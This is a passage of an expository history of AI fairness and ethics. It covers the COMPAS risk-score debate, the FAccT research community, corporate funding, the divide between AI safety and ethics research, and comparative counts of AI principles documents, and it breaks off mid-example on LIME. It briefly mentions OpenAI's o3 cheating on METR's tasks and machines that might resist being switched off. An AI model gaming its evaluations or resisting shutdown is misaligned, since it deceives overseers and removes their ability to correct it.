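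*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) tried to estimate how many crimes people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, had committed, including those that did not lead to an arrest. It used national surveys to estimate each group's chance of arrest per crime, then divided the number of arrests by that chance. Comparing people with similar arrest records can make a risk tool look less biased than it is, because the same number of arrests may reflect different amounts of crime in different groups. Risk scores also use past arrests directly. As *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains, a prediction based on a criminal record can reflect earlier unjust treatment even if race is not an input.

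Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute the common claim that fairer scores make the public less safe. Because arrest data are a weak measure of crime, they argue, an adjustment that makes a program worse at predicting arrests need not make it worse at predicting crime, and might even make it better. They are right that it need not make it worse, and this weakens any confident estimate of how much fairness reduces public safety, including the exchange of 384 wrong flags for 375 missed reoffenders. Whether it could make predictions of crime better is hard to test because, as they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes. For the same reason, nobody can use arrest records to show that the true base rates are equal.

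### What the proofs leave to courts and legislatures

The theorems show that unequal error rates do not by themselves prove that Northpointe built its program badly or with prejudice, because a calibrated score will usually produce them when base rates differ between groups. But a calibrated score can still be unjust, since the theorems take the recorded outcomes as given and do not cover how a court uses the score. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

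The consequences of a rating are often easier to change than its error rates. Suppose a higher-risk rating means 30 extra days in jail. Among people who will not reoffend, Black defendants serve an average of 13.5 extra days (30 × 0.4485) and White defendants 7.0 (30 × 0.2345). If the rating means five extra days, the difference falls from 6.4 days to 1.1 without a change to the program. If the rating instead brings an offer of drug treatment or job training, being flagged may be a benefit, and false negatives become the main concern.

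Corbett-Davies and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. They wanted to keep calibrated scores but suggested that courts consider ending money bail and using electronic monitoring to avoid jailing people unnecessarily. Flores and colleagues, who defended the statistics, also declined to endorse risk scores at sentencing. But they argued that statistical tools predict reoffending better than professional judgement alone, so abandoning them could leave defendants with something worse. An audit of COMPAS alone cannot settle this, because it does not compare the program's errors with those of judges working without it.

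The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in 2016 and upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

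## How a research community formed around fairness, accountability and transparency

When ProPublica published its COMPAS findings in 2016, a small research community was already studying what makes an automated decision fair. Computer scientists, lawyers and policy advisers had met to discuss the question in December 2014. By 2018 the community had its own conference, several sets of principles and growing funding from companies.

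### The 2014 workshop

Solon Barocas, a scholar of technology and society, and Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist whose example of rare names the White House later repeated, organised a one-day workshop in Montreal. It was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. The announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited the White House's request that year for research on discrimination in automated decisions and declared that the workshop "takes up this call". It put four questions to machine-learning researchers:

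1. How can a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, be accurate without discriminating, and which mathematical definitions of fairness are meaningful?
2. How can a classifier capture complicated patterns and still be easy to interpret?
3. Does it stay accurate once the public knows what it relies on? If a lender favours people with few credit cards, applicants can cancel cards without becoming more likely to repay.
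4. Are there practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

The theorems about COMPAS belong to the first question, and outside audits to the fourth. All four questions are about how to improve or check a classifier. Participants were also to discuss "normative and legal issues", which included whether a court or an employer should use a classifier at all.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former data scientist, described the workshop in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe. When she left her job in 2011 to study these problems, she knew of nobody else working on them. At the workshop, Sorelle Friedler presented a method that ranks people within their own group and uses only that ranking. For example, a mathematics department that wanted 40% of its graduate students to be women would rank men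 and women separately and admit the top of each list. O'Neil pointed out that this was essentially affirmative action, which she considered a point in its favour. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would prove an agency had applied the same algorithm to everyone, though not that the algorithm was just.

David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who worked with civil-rights groups in Washington, talked about how to persuade policymakers. The participants concluded that Congress heard cherry-picked examples of the technology working well, and that they needed cherry-picked examples of their own, preferably ones with innocent victims.

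### The Principles for Accountable Algorithms

Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues turned these concerns into instructions for developers and product managers in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. Eleven of the 13 authors worked at universities, one (Barocas) at Microsoft Research and one at Google. They start from the premise that a human is always responsible for what an algorithm decides, so "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. They then set out five principles, which they consider equally important.

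| Principle | What developers should provide | One of the suggested first steps |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A way for people to have harm put right, and a named person in charge of doing so | Plan how to retire the system |
| Explainability | Explanations of decisions and data in non-technical terms | Consider a model simple enough to interpret directly |
| Accuracy | A record of the sources of error and uncertainty | Check a random sample of the data by hand and publish the error rate |
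| Auditability | Enough disclosure for outsiders to probe the system | Write terms of service that allow automated audits |
| Fairness | Decisions without discriminatory or unjust effects on different groups | Compare false positives and false negatives between groups |

Developers would answer questions about each principle in a Social Impact Statement. They would review the statement at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publish it when the system launched.

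Some of this advice is concrete enough to have made a difference. A company that followed the last step in the table would have calculated the error rates that ProPublica had to reconstruct from public records. But the principles are "purposefully under-specified". The one on fairness doesn't specify which differences are unjust, so Northpointe could have published its own figures and ProPublica's and still maintained that COMPAS was fair.

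The document leaves out privacy and experiments on people on purpose, because they are "well-covered elsewhere". Privacy did have its own laws and specialists, and the document encourages developers to consider it as well. But the omission caused a problem, because the advice on auditability asks developers to make training data available where an audit needs it. Removing names would not make that safe, as the Netflix ratings showed. For a tool like COMPAS, the training data would be criminal records. Developers who used the five principles as a checklist would find a reason to release such data and no principle against doing so.

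Physical safety appears only in a question about "realistic worst case scenarios", and none of the questions is about whether a system should exist at all. Developers write the statement themselves, and the only check on it is that the public can read it.

### New organisations and a new label

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, addressed the privacy problem in a set of seven principles. Its US policy council approved them early in 2017, and its European counterpart joined in a statement on 25 May. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) reproduces the principles: awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. According to the statement, public scrutiny of training data is best for finding mistakes, but concerns about privacy,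 trade secrets or people gaming the system can justify restricting access to qualified and authorised individuals.

The ACM also said regulators should encourage ways for people to question decisions and obtain redress. It held institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when nobody could explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. Under this principle, a company could not use a model's complexity as an excuse. The ACM did not list fairness as a separate principle. It said institutions should routinely test for discriminatory harm, but only encouraged them to publish the results.

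*The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) describes the Partnership on AI, formed in 2016, as a coalition of large AI companies that aimed to develop best practices. Its members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded at New York University in 2017, was more critical of the industry, although Crawford worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google.

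The workshop grew into the FAT* Conference, later renamed FAccT, which was first held on 23 and 24 February 2018, also at New York University. The conference brought together the 2014 workshop's successors and similar meetings on recommender systems and language processing. It relied on grants and unrestricted gifts, and large technology companies became major sponsors. *Gender Shades* was among its first papers. The conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) also began in 2018.

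The name "responsible AI" came from business. Tollon and Vallor trace it to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms used it as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for research on making products fairer, safer and more transparent. Academics already called the subject "AI ethics". Tollon and Vallor suggest that firms preferred "responsible" because ethics invites open questions about justice and the good life, while responsibility can mean following the right process with the right checklist. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the words, not from company records. The label later spread to governments, universities and campaigners, who used it to ask for more than the companies had offered.

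### Counting the papers

Tollon and Vallor report that the number of articles with both an AI term and "ethics" or "ethical" in their titles rose from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020, figures they credit to Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics*. AI research as a whole also grew. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a tenfold increase in ten years, compared with a 34-fold increase in ethics titles in five. The two counts cover different publications, but the gap is large enough that ethics very probably became a larger share of AI research.

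These counts are a poor measure of the field's size because they depend heavily on the wording of titles. Neither *Gender Shades* nor the papers that proved the COMPAS theorems have an AI term or "ethics" in their titles.

A larger study with a similar problem, *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018), searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading conferences and journals for 28 words and phrases, including "ethics", "privacy", "law" and "unemployment". At the four main AI conferences, it found 13 matches in 2015 and 23 in 2017, at most about 1% of the titles at each conference. Prates, Avelar and Lamb concluded that the leading venues paid little attention to ethics. But their list lacked "fairness", "transparency" and "safety", and their search would have missed *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the 2016 NIPS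 paper in which Srebro and two colleagues proposed equal error rates.

The list probably also matched papers that had nothing to do with ethics, even though Prates and colleagues removed irrelevant matches by hand. In one group of engineering journals, there were 0.32 matches per title in 1992 and 0.14 in 2017. Engineers are unlikely to have written about ethics more than twice as often in 1992, so the matches probably included words such as "law" that have other meanings in engineering.

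In a later count from the same university, published in AI Index (2021), ethics-related titles at AI and robotics conferences more than doubled between 2015 and 2020 but remained a small share of all titles. CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* used a broader list of 13 terms associated with trustworthy AI and found at least one in about 14% of 2.3 million publications from 2010 to 2021. Many of those papers use the terms in a different sense, including one with "fairness" in its title that is about sharing capacity on WiFi networks. There is good evidence that interest grew, but the field's share of AI research could be 1% or several times that.

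### A turn from safety to fairness, or two communities

Tollon and Vallor's history gives some support to the idea that AI ethics began with speculation about superintelligence and then turned to present harms. The first conference they identify on the ethics of AI, in 2012, dealt with machines with general, human-like intelligence, including whether they would stay predictable. From 2016, the prominent cases involved recruitment, face analysis and criminal sentencing.

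The dates fit better with fairness and safety research being two separate communities. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014, the Montreal workshop took place that December, and the open letter on beneficial AI followed in January 2015. In 2016, ProPublica's article and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out within months of each other. The workshop's announcement drew on the White House's concern with discrimination and did not mention superintelligence. Safety research also continued. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were about both.

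Roytburg and Miller then examined who wrote papers together, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, and

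(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%.

If researchers chose collaborators without regard to field, about half of these collaborations would stay within one field, so the separation is real. But the calculation has no category for authors who had worked on both subjects, and judging by their keywords, 51% of the 4,564 authors had. The headline figure therefore either leaves them out or assigns them to one side. The "mixed" category is also loose, since an author with many safety papers is counted in it on the basis of a single ethics keyword.

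Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this fragility arises because a few people write very many papers, which would be true with or without a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is better evidence of distance between the fields.

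Researchers can use each other's work without writing papers together, so in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what papers discuss. They collected 1,775 ethics papers, all from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Another 72 papers put the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 seriously connected them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field (1.48% compared with 0.34%), but 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to it.

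Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which the scores cannot establish. A paper on saliency maps may leave out loss of control because the subject is outside its scope. Without a comparison with other neighbouring fields, it is also unclear whether 95.4% is unusual. The scores are themselves uncertain, because the researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and revised some of their scores.

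AI safety and AI ethics share problems, including unreliable benchmarks, systems that nobody can interpret, and models that fail when conditions change. They overlap most often in work on value alignment, the attempt to make a system act on human values. Safety researchers supply methods for this work, and ethics researchers ask whose values the system should act on. Working separately does practical harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups, and a team that tested only for toxicity would count such a change as an improvement.

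### The case for each field's priorities

People who put safety first argue that if a machine far more capable than people pursued a harmful goal, there might be no second chance to correct it, so researchers need a solution before anyone builds such a machine. They also argue that even a small probability of this could outweigh many ordinary harms, since a 1% chance of disaster for eight billion people is as bad, on average, as a certain disaster for 80 million. Some also criticize demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" as too vague for an engineer to act on, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument.

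Ethics researchers answer that the 1% is a guess, whereas wrongful debts and missed medical care have already happened to identifiable people, often with little power to object. They argue that work on hypothetical disasters takes limited money, talent and attention away from those people, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Some ethics papers also object that fears of losing control assume abilities that the systems in use often lack. That objection was stronger in 2022, before METR caught OpenAI's o3 cheating on its tasks.

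The scoping argument is weak against fairness research, whose theorems are as exact as anything in AI safety, but it has some merit against broader demands for justice. The distraction argument depends on whether one field loses when the other gains. The publication counts do not show this, but the fields are more likely to compete for funding and lawmakers' attention, which neither study measured.

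### Company money and influence

The conference and many of its researchers received money from the companies whose products they studied. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare this with the tobacco industry's funding of science. They argue that in both cases funding helps the industry appear socially responsible, influence events and decisions at universities, steer research questions, and find sympathetic academics it can promote. The comparison shows how money could distort research, but it is weaker evidence that money did so in a particular case, since similar funding can have different results.

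In 2019, after 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, Rodrigo Ochigame argued in The Intercept that Silicon Valley's promotion of "ethical AI" was a "strategic lobbying effort" that used universities to gain legitimacy. The lab and a Harvard centre anchored a $27 million fund for work on AI ethics and governance, and the lab's director, Joi Ito, had financed many projects from it. Ito told Ochigame that he had informally advised Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should fund.

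Ochigame conceded that some of the research was useful, but claimed in The Intercept's article that most of the well-funded work favoured voluntary or moderate adjustments to controversial technologies over legal restrictions. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, similarly describes a "virtue economy" in which companies buy from university ethics labs. Ochigame's evidence about Ito and Schmidt is first-hand and shows how close donors and researchers were. Supporting his claim about most well-funded work would require a count of funded projects and their recommendations. *Gender Shades*, which embarrassed Microsoft and IBM, is a counterexample from the same lab.

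In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) found that 89.9% of 1,771 firms with at least one US patent in AI had published nothing on responsible AI from 2010 to 2022. They used a trained classifier to sort the firms' papers.

Only 519 of the firms had published any AI research, so nearly four in five of those with no responsible-AI papers had no AI papers at all. Among the 519, 65.5% had published nothing on responsible AI and 11.2% had published five or more papers on it. The leading firms still did much less of this work, relative to their other AI research, than leading universities did. Published papers also leave out companies' internal work, though unpublished work is of little use to outsiders who want to check a product.

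A few companies can strongly influence a field even when participation across the industry is low. Of the 50 most-cited papers at three responsible-AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, half had at least one author from industry, and Google and Microsoft were the most represented. Ahmed and colleagues take this as evidence that the companies' research was substantial and not merely for show. But companies decide how long their employees' independent research continues, and nine of those 25 papers had authors who had since been dismissed or had left their companies.

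### Marginalised groups in the conference papers

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues asked whether the research dealt with the people it was meant to help. They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of 526 papers, nearly everything FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to 2021, and rated how far each addressed unequal effects on different groups. Two people rated most of the papers independently and almost always agreed.

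About 40% of the papers mentioned no effect on people or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only in passing. Unequal effects were a substantial part of 17% of the papers and the main subject of 9%. Race and gender were named most often by far, in 102 and 89 papers, while disability appeared in five. Birhane and colleagues called the overall treatment of marginalised groups "shallow".

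Their criticism is most convincing for the COMPAS data. Many papers used ProPublica's records to demonstrate a new fairness method without discussing why police arrest some people more than others, or whether a fairer risk score would help defendants. Using the data as a standard test set also made it easy to overlook the mistake in ProPublica's dates, which Barenstein described only in 2019.

The percentages are less clear-cut because the rating scheme would count a paper about methods of explanation against the field for not naming a group, even though such a paper can be useful. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that some good papers, such as one on China's social credit system, did not fit their categories.

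The field was also improving. The share of papers that gave unequal effects substantial attention rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021, and the share that mentioned no effects fell from 61% to 29%. The latter fell most at AIES, from 70% to 34%. If AI ethics did turn from abstract questions to present harms, these figures are the clearest measure of that shift, which took place in a community that safety researchers seldom joined.

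## What the published AI principles say

The seven principles that the ACM approved in 2017 were one of dozens of principles documents, which are published lists of values that a company, government or other body says should guide AI. Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard, recalled in Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she felt she was hearing about a new one "every other day". She noticed that some vocabulary recurred and wanted to know how similar the documents were, a question that several teams tried to answer by counting.

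### How researchers count principles

The largest early count came from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They gathered documents from four web pages that listed them, from Google searches, and from the references in documents they had already found. By 23 April 2019 they had 84.
2. One researcher read the documents and tagged each relevant passage with a short label, or code, such as "consent" or "redress". This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles.
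3. Two researchers sorted those codes into broader themes and ended up with eleven.
4. They counted the documents in which each theme appeared.

Transparency was the most common theme, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Non-maleficence, which means avoiding harm, and responsibility appeared in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in six. Jobin and colleagues saw agreement emerging on the five most common themes, but large differences in what people meant by them.

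Two smaller counts soon followed. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 documents, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22. The table gives the percentage of documents in which each theme appeared. The figures for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* are those reported in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023).

| Theme | Jobin (84 documents) | Fjeld (36) | Hagendorff (22) |
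|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 73% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% | 73% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 82% |

A high percentage does not mean that a principle is important. Jobin and colleagues considered the possibility that transparency appears often because it is a means to other ends. People who care about fairness, privacy or accountability all have a reason to ask for disclosure. A low percentage can also be misleading. The *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, which are in both Jobin's and Hagendorff's samples, leave out privacy because other documents cover it well. The law covers it too, but *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, the published version of the study by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, excluded legal sources from its search.

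The counts also give very short and very long documents equal weight. Hagendorff's sample includes a 75-word list from Microsoft and a 108,092-word report from the engineering association IEEE. The counts measure only what an organisation wrote. Microsoft's list includes fairness but contains nothing about the errors that *Gender Shades* found in the company's software.

Corrêa and colleagues later assembled a larger sample of 200 documents from 37 countries, published between 2014 and 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. They also recorded whether each document proposed legally binding rules or only guidelines, and a document could propose both. Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI* reports that most did not call for binding rules. These figures describe the regulation that the documents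 propose, not their own legal force. The share of AI principles that a court could enforce is therefore a different figure, and probably lower than the share that propose binding rules.

### Why the privacy counts differ

Privacy appears in 56% of the documents in one study and 97% in another. Both figures can be right because the researchers chose different documents and defined privacy differently.

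Jobin and colleagues accepted any institutional document that took an ethical position on AI or a related subject. Their sample includes a French report on the ethics of robotics research, a statement on AI in radiology, and a paper on malicious uses of AI. Fjeld and colleagues excluded documents on areas such as robotics and data science. Hagendorff wanted documents meant to cover the whole of AI ethics, and he included a few company lists because they were well known. A list meant to be complete is more likely to mention any given topic, such as privacy, than a report on one subject.

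The results also depend on how each study defined its themes. Jobin and colleagues' privacy theme covered only privacy itself and personal or private information. They put the code "consent" under freedom and autonomy, and "security" under non-maleficence. Fjeld and colleagues' privacy theme combined eight narrower principles, including consent, the right to have data erased, and support for data-protection laws. If a company wrote, "We will ask for your consent before using your data," the sentence would count towards privacy in Fjeld's study but might count only towards freedom in Jobin's.

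The other themes suggest that definitions explain much of the gap. Jobin and colleagues used only two terms for privacy and four for responsibility, and the two studies differ by 41 and 26 percentage points on those themes. They used eight or more terms for each of the other three themes, where the studies differ by 7 to 19 points. The choice of documents alone would not obviously make the gaps follow the number of terms. But five themes are too few to be sure, and the fairness gap could not have exceeded 19 points because Fjeld's figure was already 100%. A proper test would apply both sets of definitions to the same documents. Corrêa and colleagues complained that none of the earlier teams had released data in a form that let others replicate the results, and they published their own data set.

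Hagendorff's coding rule was stricter in a different way, counting an issue only if a document discussed it in at least one paragraph, unless the whole document was very short. He also treated transparency and explainability as separate issues, finding them in 16 and 10 documents respectively, whereas Jobin and colleagues combined them. This may explain why transparency ranks lower in his study, since splitting a theme leaves fewer documents counted under each part.

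Counts can also change as researchers repeat them. In the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff found privacy in 17 of 21 documents (81%), and in the published version he found it in 18 of 22 (82%). Corrêa and colleagues give his figure as 77% of 21 documents, apparently because they divided the first version's count (17) by the second version's total (22).

The principles in academic papers are similar to those in the guidelines. *Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 27 studies and found transparency in 17, privacy in 16, accountability in 15 and fairness in 14. This only weakly confirms the counts from the guidelines, because scholars of AI ethics write largely about those guidelines.

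### Who wrote the documents

The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents in Jobin's sample, or 40%. No African or South American country had a document of its own in the sample, and neither did China. The researchers could include only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and they acknowledged that the sample may have been skewed towards English-language documents. Corrêa and colleagues could also read Portuguese and Spanish, and they searched more widely. Even so, most of their 200 documents came from Western Europe, North America and Asia.

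Western dominance is real, though the choice of languages exaggerates it. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examined which guidelines Chinese scholars refer to when they write about AI ethics. Of the 110 publications that referred to any, more than half used European texts, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation and the 2019 guidelines of an EU expert group. Only 28 referred to Chinese government guidelines, while 37 referred to the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

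Hagendorff's sample of 22 documents also includes four annual reports by the AI Now Institute and two versions of the same IEEE report. This repetition hardly affects the counts for common themes, but it can distort those for rare ones. Between the preprint and the published version, he added one AI Now report, and the number of documents that discuss the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and poorly paid data labelling, rose from one to two.

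### What the documents leave out

Hagendorff studied the gaps in the 22 documents as well as their agreement. None discussed industry funding of AI research, hardly any discussed political abuse such as automated propaganda and deepfakes, and only three mentioned protection for whistleblowers. None examined in detail when software makes better or worse decisions than people, which was the unresolved question in the COMPAS dispute. He acknowledged that some gaps came from his own selection. For example, the documents said little about robots because he had excluded guidelines on them.

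Hagendorff wrongly reported that the guidelines do not discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He suggested that this was because most of their authors were computer scientists, not philosophers. His sample includes the Asilomar AI Principles, which mention "catastrophic or existential risks", and the OpenAI Charter, whose main subject is artificial general intelligence. Both are under 700 words long, so even brief mentions should arguably have counted under his rule. He coded the documents alone, and a second reader might have caught the mistake.

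He also tried to explain why some principles were more common than others. He argued that the most frequent ones are those that engineers can express mathematically and address with technical fixes. Differential privacy and the definitions of fairness in the COMPAS debate partly support this. But the common good and well-being, which nobody can express as a formula, appeared in 16 of his 22 documents, as many as transparency or safety. Laws also protected privacy and prohibited discrimination long before engineers had algorithms for either, and those laws could explain the two principles' popularity just as well.

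His other explanation is weaker. Drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, he suggested that accountability, privacy and fairness reflect a male, justice-based way of thinking about ethics, and that an ethics of care would pay more attention to relationships and social context. Women were 41.7% of the authors he could identify, or 31.3% without the AI Now reports. But he had no usable figure on authors' sex for half of the documents, and the AI Now reports, which he considered closest to an ethics of care, also discuss fairness.

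### Different meanings of transparency

Transparency is the most common principle in Jobin's sample, but the documents differ greatly on what should be disclosed. The table shows how five demands identified by Jobin and colleagues would apply to a bank whose software has refused someone a loan.

| Document | What organisations should disclose | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto Declaration, from Access Now and Amnesty International | Their use of AI | That software was involved |
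| Position paper by a Green working group in the EU | Source code | The code, though not necessarily why it refused her |
| Statement by the Royal College of Physicians | The evidence for using AI | How well the software works in general |
| Universal Guidelines, from the Public Voice coalition | Who is responsible for the AI | Whom to complain to |
| DeepMind's ethics principles | Investments in AI | Nothing about her application |

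A bank could meet any one of these demands and ignore the other four. All five documents count equally towards the 73. None of the five disclosures would necessarily tell the applicant why the bank turned her down, which is what she most wants to know. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the transparency of an organisation from that of an algorithm. The last two rows concern only the organisation.

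Data-protection authorities and nonprofits mostly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions, according to Jobin and colleagues. A company that builds its own explanation tool keeps more control, because it also decides what the tool explains. An independent auditor can look for problems that the company would rather not disclose.

Other principles have the same problem. Corrêa and colleagues contrast a 2018 Chinese white paper with an Indian discussion paper on AI strategy, both of which support privacy. In their reading, the Chinese paper accepts that AI can gather more information about people than they have agreed to share, while the Indian paper aims to make the public aware enough to give real consent.

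Agreeing on a list of principles also doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict. Reducing bias may require larger and more varied data sets, while protecting privacy may require collecting less data, as with IBM's Flickr photographs. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority and how organisations should resolve such conflicts. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* criticises comparative studies for concentrating on where the guidelines converge. This criticism fits the studies' tables better than the studies as a whole, since Jobin and colleagues devoted most of their results to differences in meaning. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt included such hidden disagreement in a broader critique of principles.

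### Asilomar, the OECD and UNESCO

Three influential texts were adopted by very different groups, which a simple count does not show. The Future of Life Institute developed the Asilomar AI Principles at a conference in California in January 2017, and kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. The OECD's member governments adopted their principles in May 2019 and updated them in 2024. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. None of the three is legally binding.

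| | Asilomar | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 23 short principles | Five principles and five recommendations to governments | Four values, ten principles and detailed policy advice |
| Fairness | Share the benefits of AI widely | Respect equality, non-discrimination and social justice | Prevent discrimination and give everyone access to the benefits |
| Safety | Keep systems safe throughout their working lives; plan for catastrophic risks | Avoid unreasonable risks in normal use and foreseeable misuse | Avoid unwanted harm and vulnerability to attack |
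| Superintelligence | Develop it only for the benefit of all humanity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Uses ruled out | An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | None by name | Social scoring and mass surveillance |

Hagendorff counts twelve issues in each of the Asilomar and OECD texts, including privacy, fairness, transparency and safety. But none of the 23 Asilomar principles mentions bias or discrimination. The closest are a general commitment to human dignity and rights, and two principles on sharing the benefits of AI. A company could follow all 23 and still sell software that works badly for one racial group, as long as it considered the product beneficial overall.

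The Asilomar principles focus more on the future. *FLI's Asilomar AI Principles* (2019) divides them into research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues, and links its long-term perspective to the institute's aim of reducing existential risk. The first principle, which Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019) reproduces, says the goal should be to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The last five warn against assuming an upper limit on what AI will be able to do, and call for strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves. Governments that negotiated later texts left out superintelligence. The closest the OECD came was a provision in the 2024 update that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. That would help with a faulty delivery robot, and also with the kind of machine that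 Bostrom feared would resist being switched off, but nobody knows how to guarantee it.

The three texts also differ in the transparency they would require of a court risk score such as COMPAS. The Asilomar principles require anyone who uses an autonomous system in judicial decisions to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Northpointe could arguably have met this requirement by explaining its formula to an official in confidence, without telling defendants anything. The OECD principles call for giving people harmed by a system the information they need to challenge its output. UNESCO's recommendation adds that people should know when AI has influenced a decision about them and be able to ask for the reasons and request a review by a member of staff.

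Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, criticised the Asilomar text within weeks of the conference. Its two transparency principles apply only when an AI system has already caused harm or when a court uses one. He considered this much too narrow for a technology that the same document describes as likely to transform life on Earth, because many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to notice. People will not ask for an explanation of a harm they have not noticed. His objection also applies to a right to challenge a decision, which is of little use to people who do not know that software made it. For example, someone who is never shown an advertisement for a well-paid job would not know there was a decision to challenge.

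The later texts fill some of the gaps that Hagendorff identified. The OECD's 2024 update covers misinformation that AI amplifies. Under UNESCO's recommendation, governments should assess the energy use and carbon footprint of AI, as well as the effects of mining raw materials for its hardware. The recommendation also requires organisations to justify using AI at all by showing that the method is appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Under this test, Robodebt officials would have had to explain, before sending any notices, why averaging annual income was a suitable way to calculate fortnightly debts.

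## Tests of explanations and documentation as forms of transparency

Transparency was the most common principle in the AI guidelines, but it covered demands as different as publishing source code and naming the people responsible for a system. Most of the practical work has gone into three forms of it:

- An explanation tells someone why a system produced a particular result, such as a refused loan.
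- Documentation describes a model or data set to people who might use it.
- Disclosure tells the public how a company works, including where it gets its data and who tests its products.

Researchers have run experiments on whether explanations help people make better decisions, while studies of documentation and disclosure have mostly counted what developers wrote down.

### How LIME explains a refused loan

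*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which can explain a prediction by any model without access to the model's code. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply on cases similar to the one being explained.

Suppose a woman earns £30,000 and has been in her job for a year. A bank's model puts her risk of defaulting on a loan at 40%, and the bank refuses anyone above 15%. A much simplified version of LIME, with invented numbers, would work like this:

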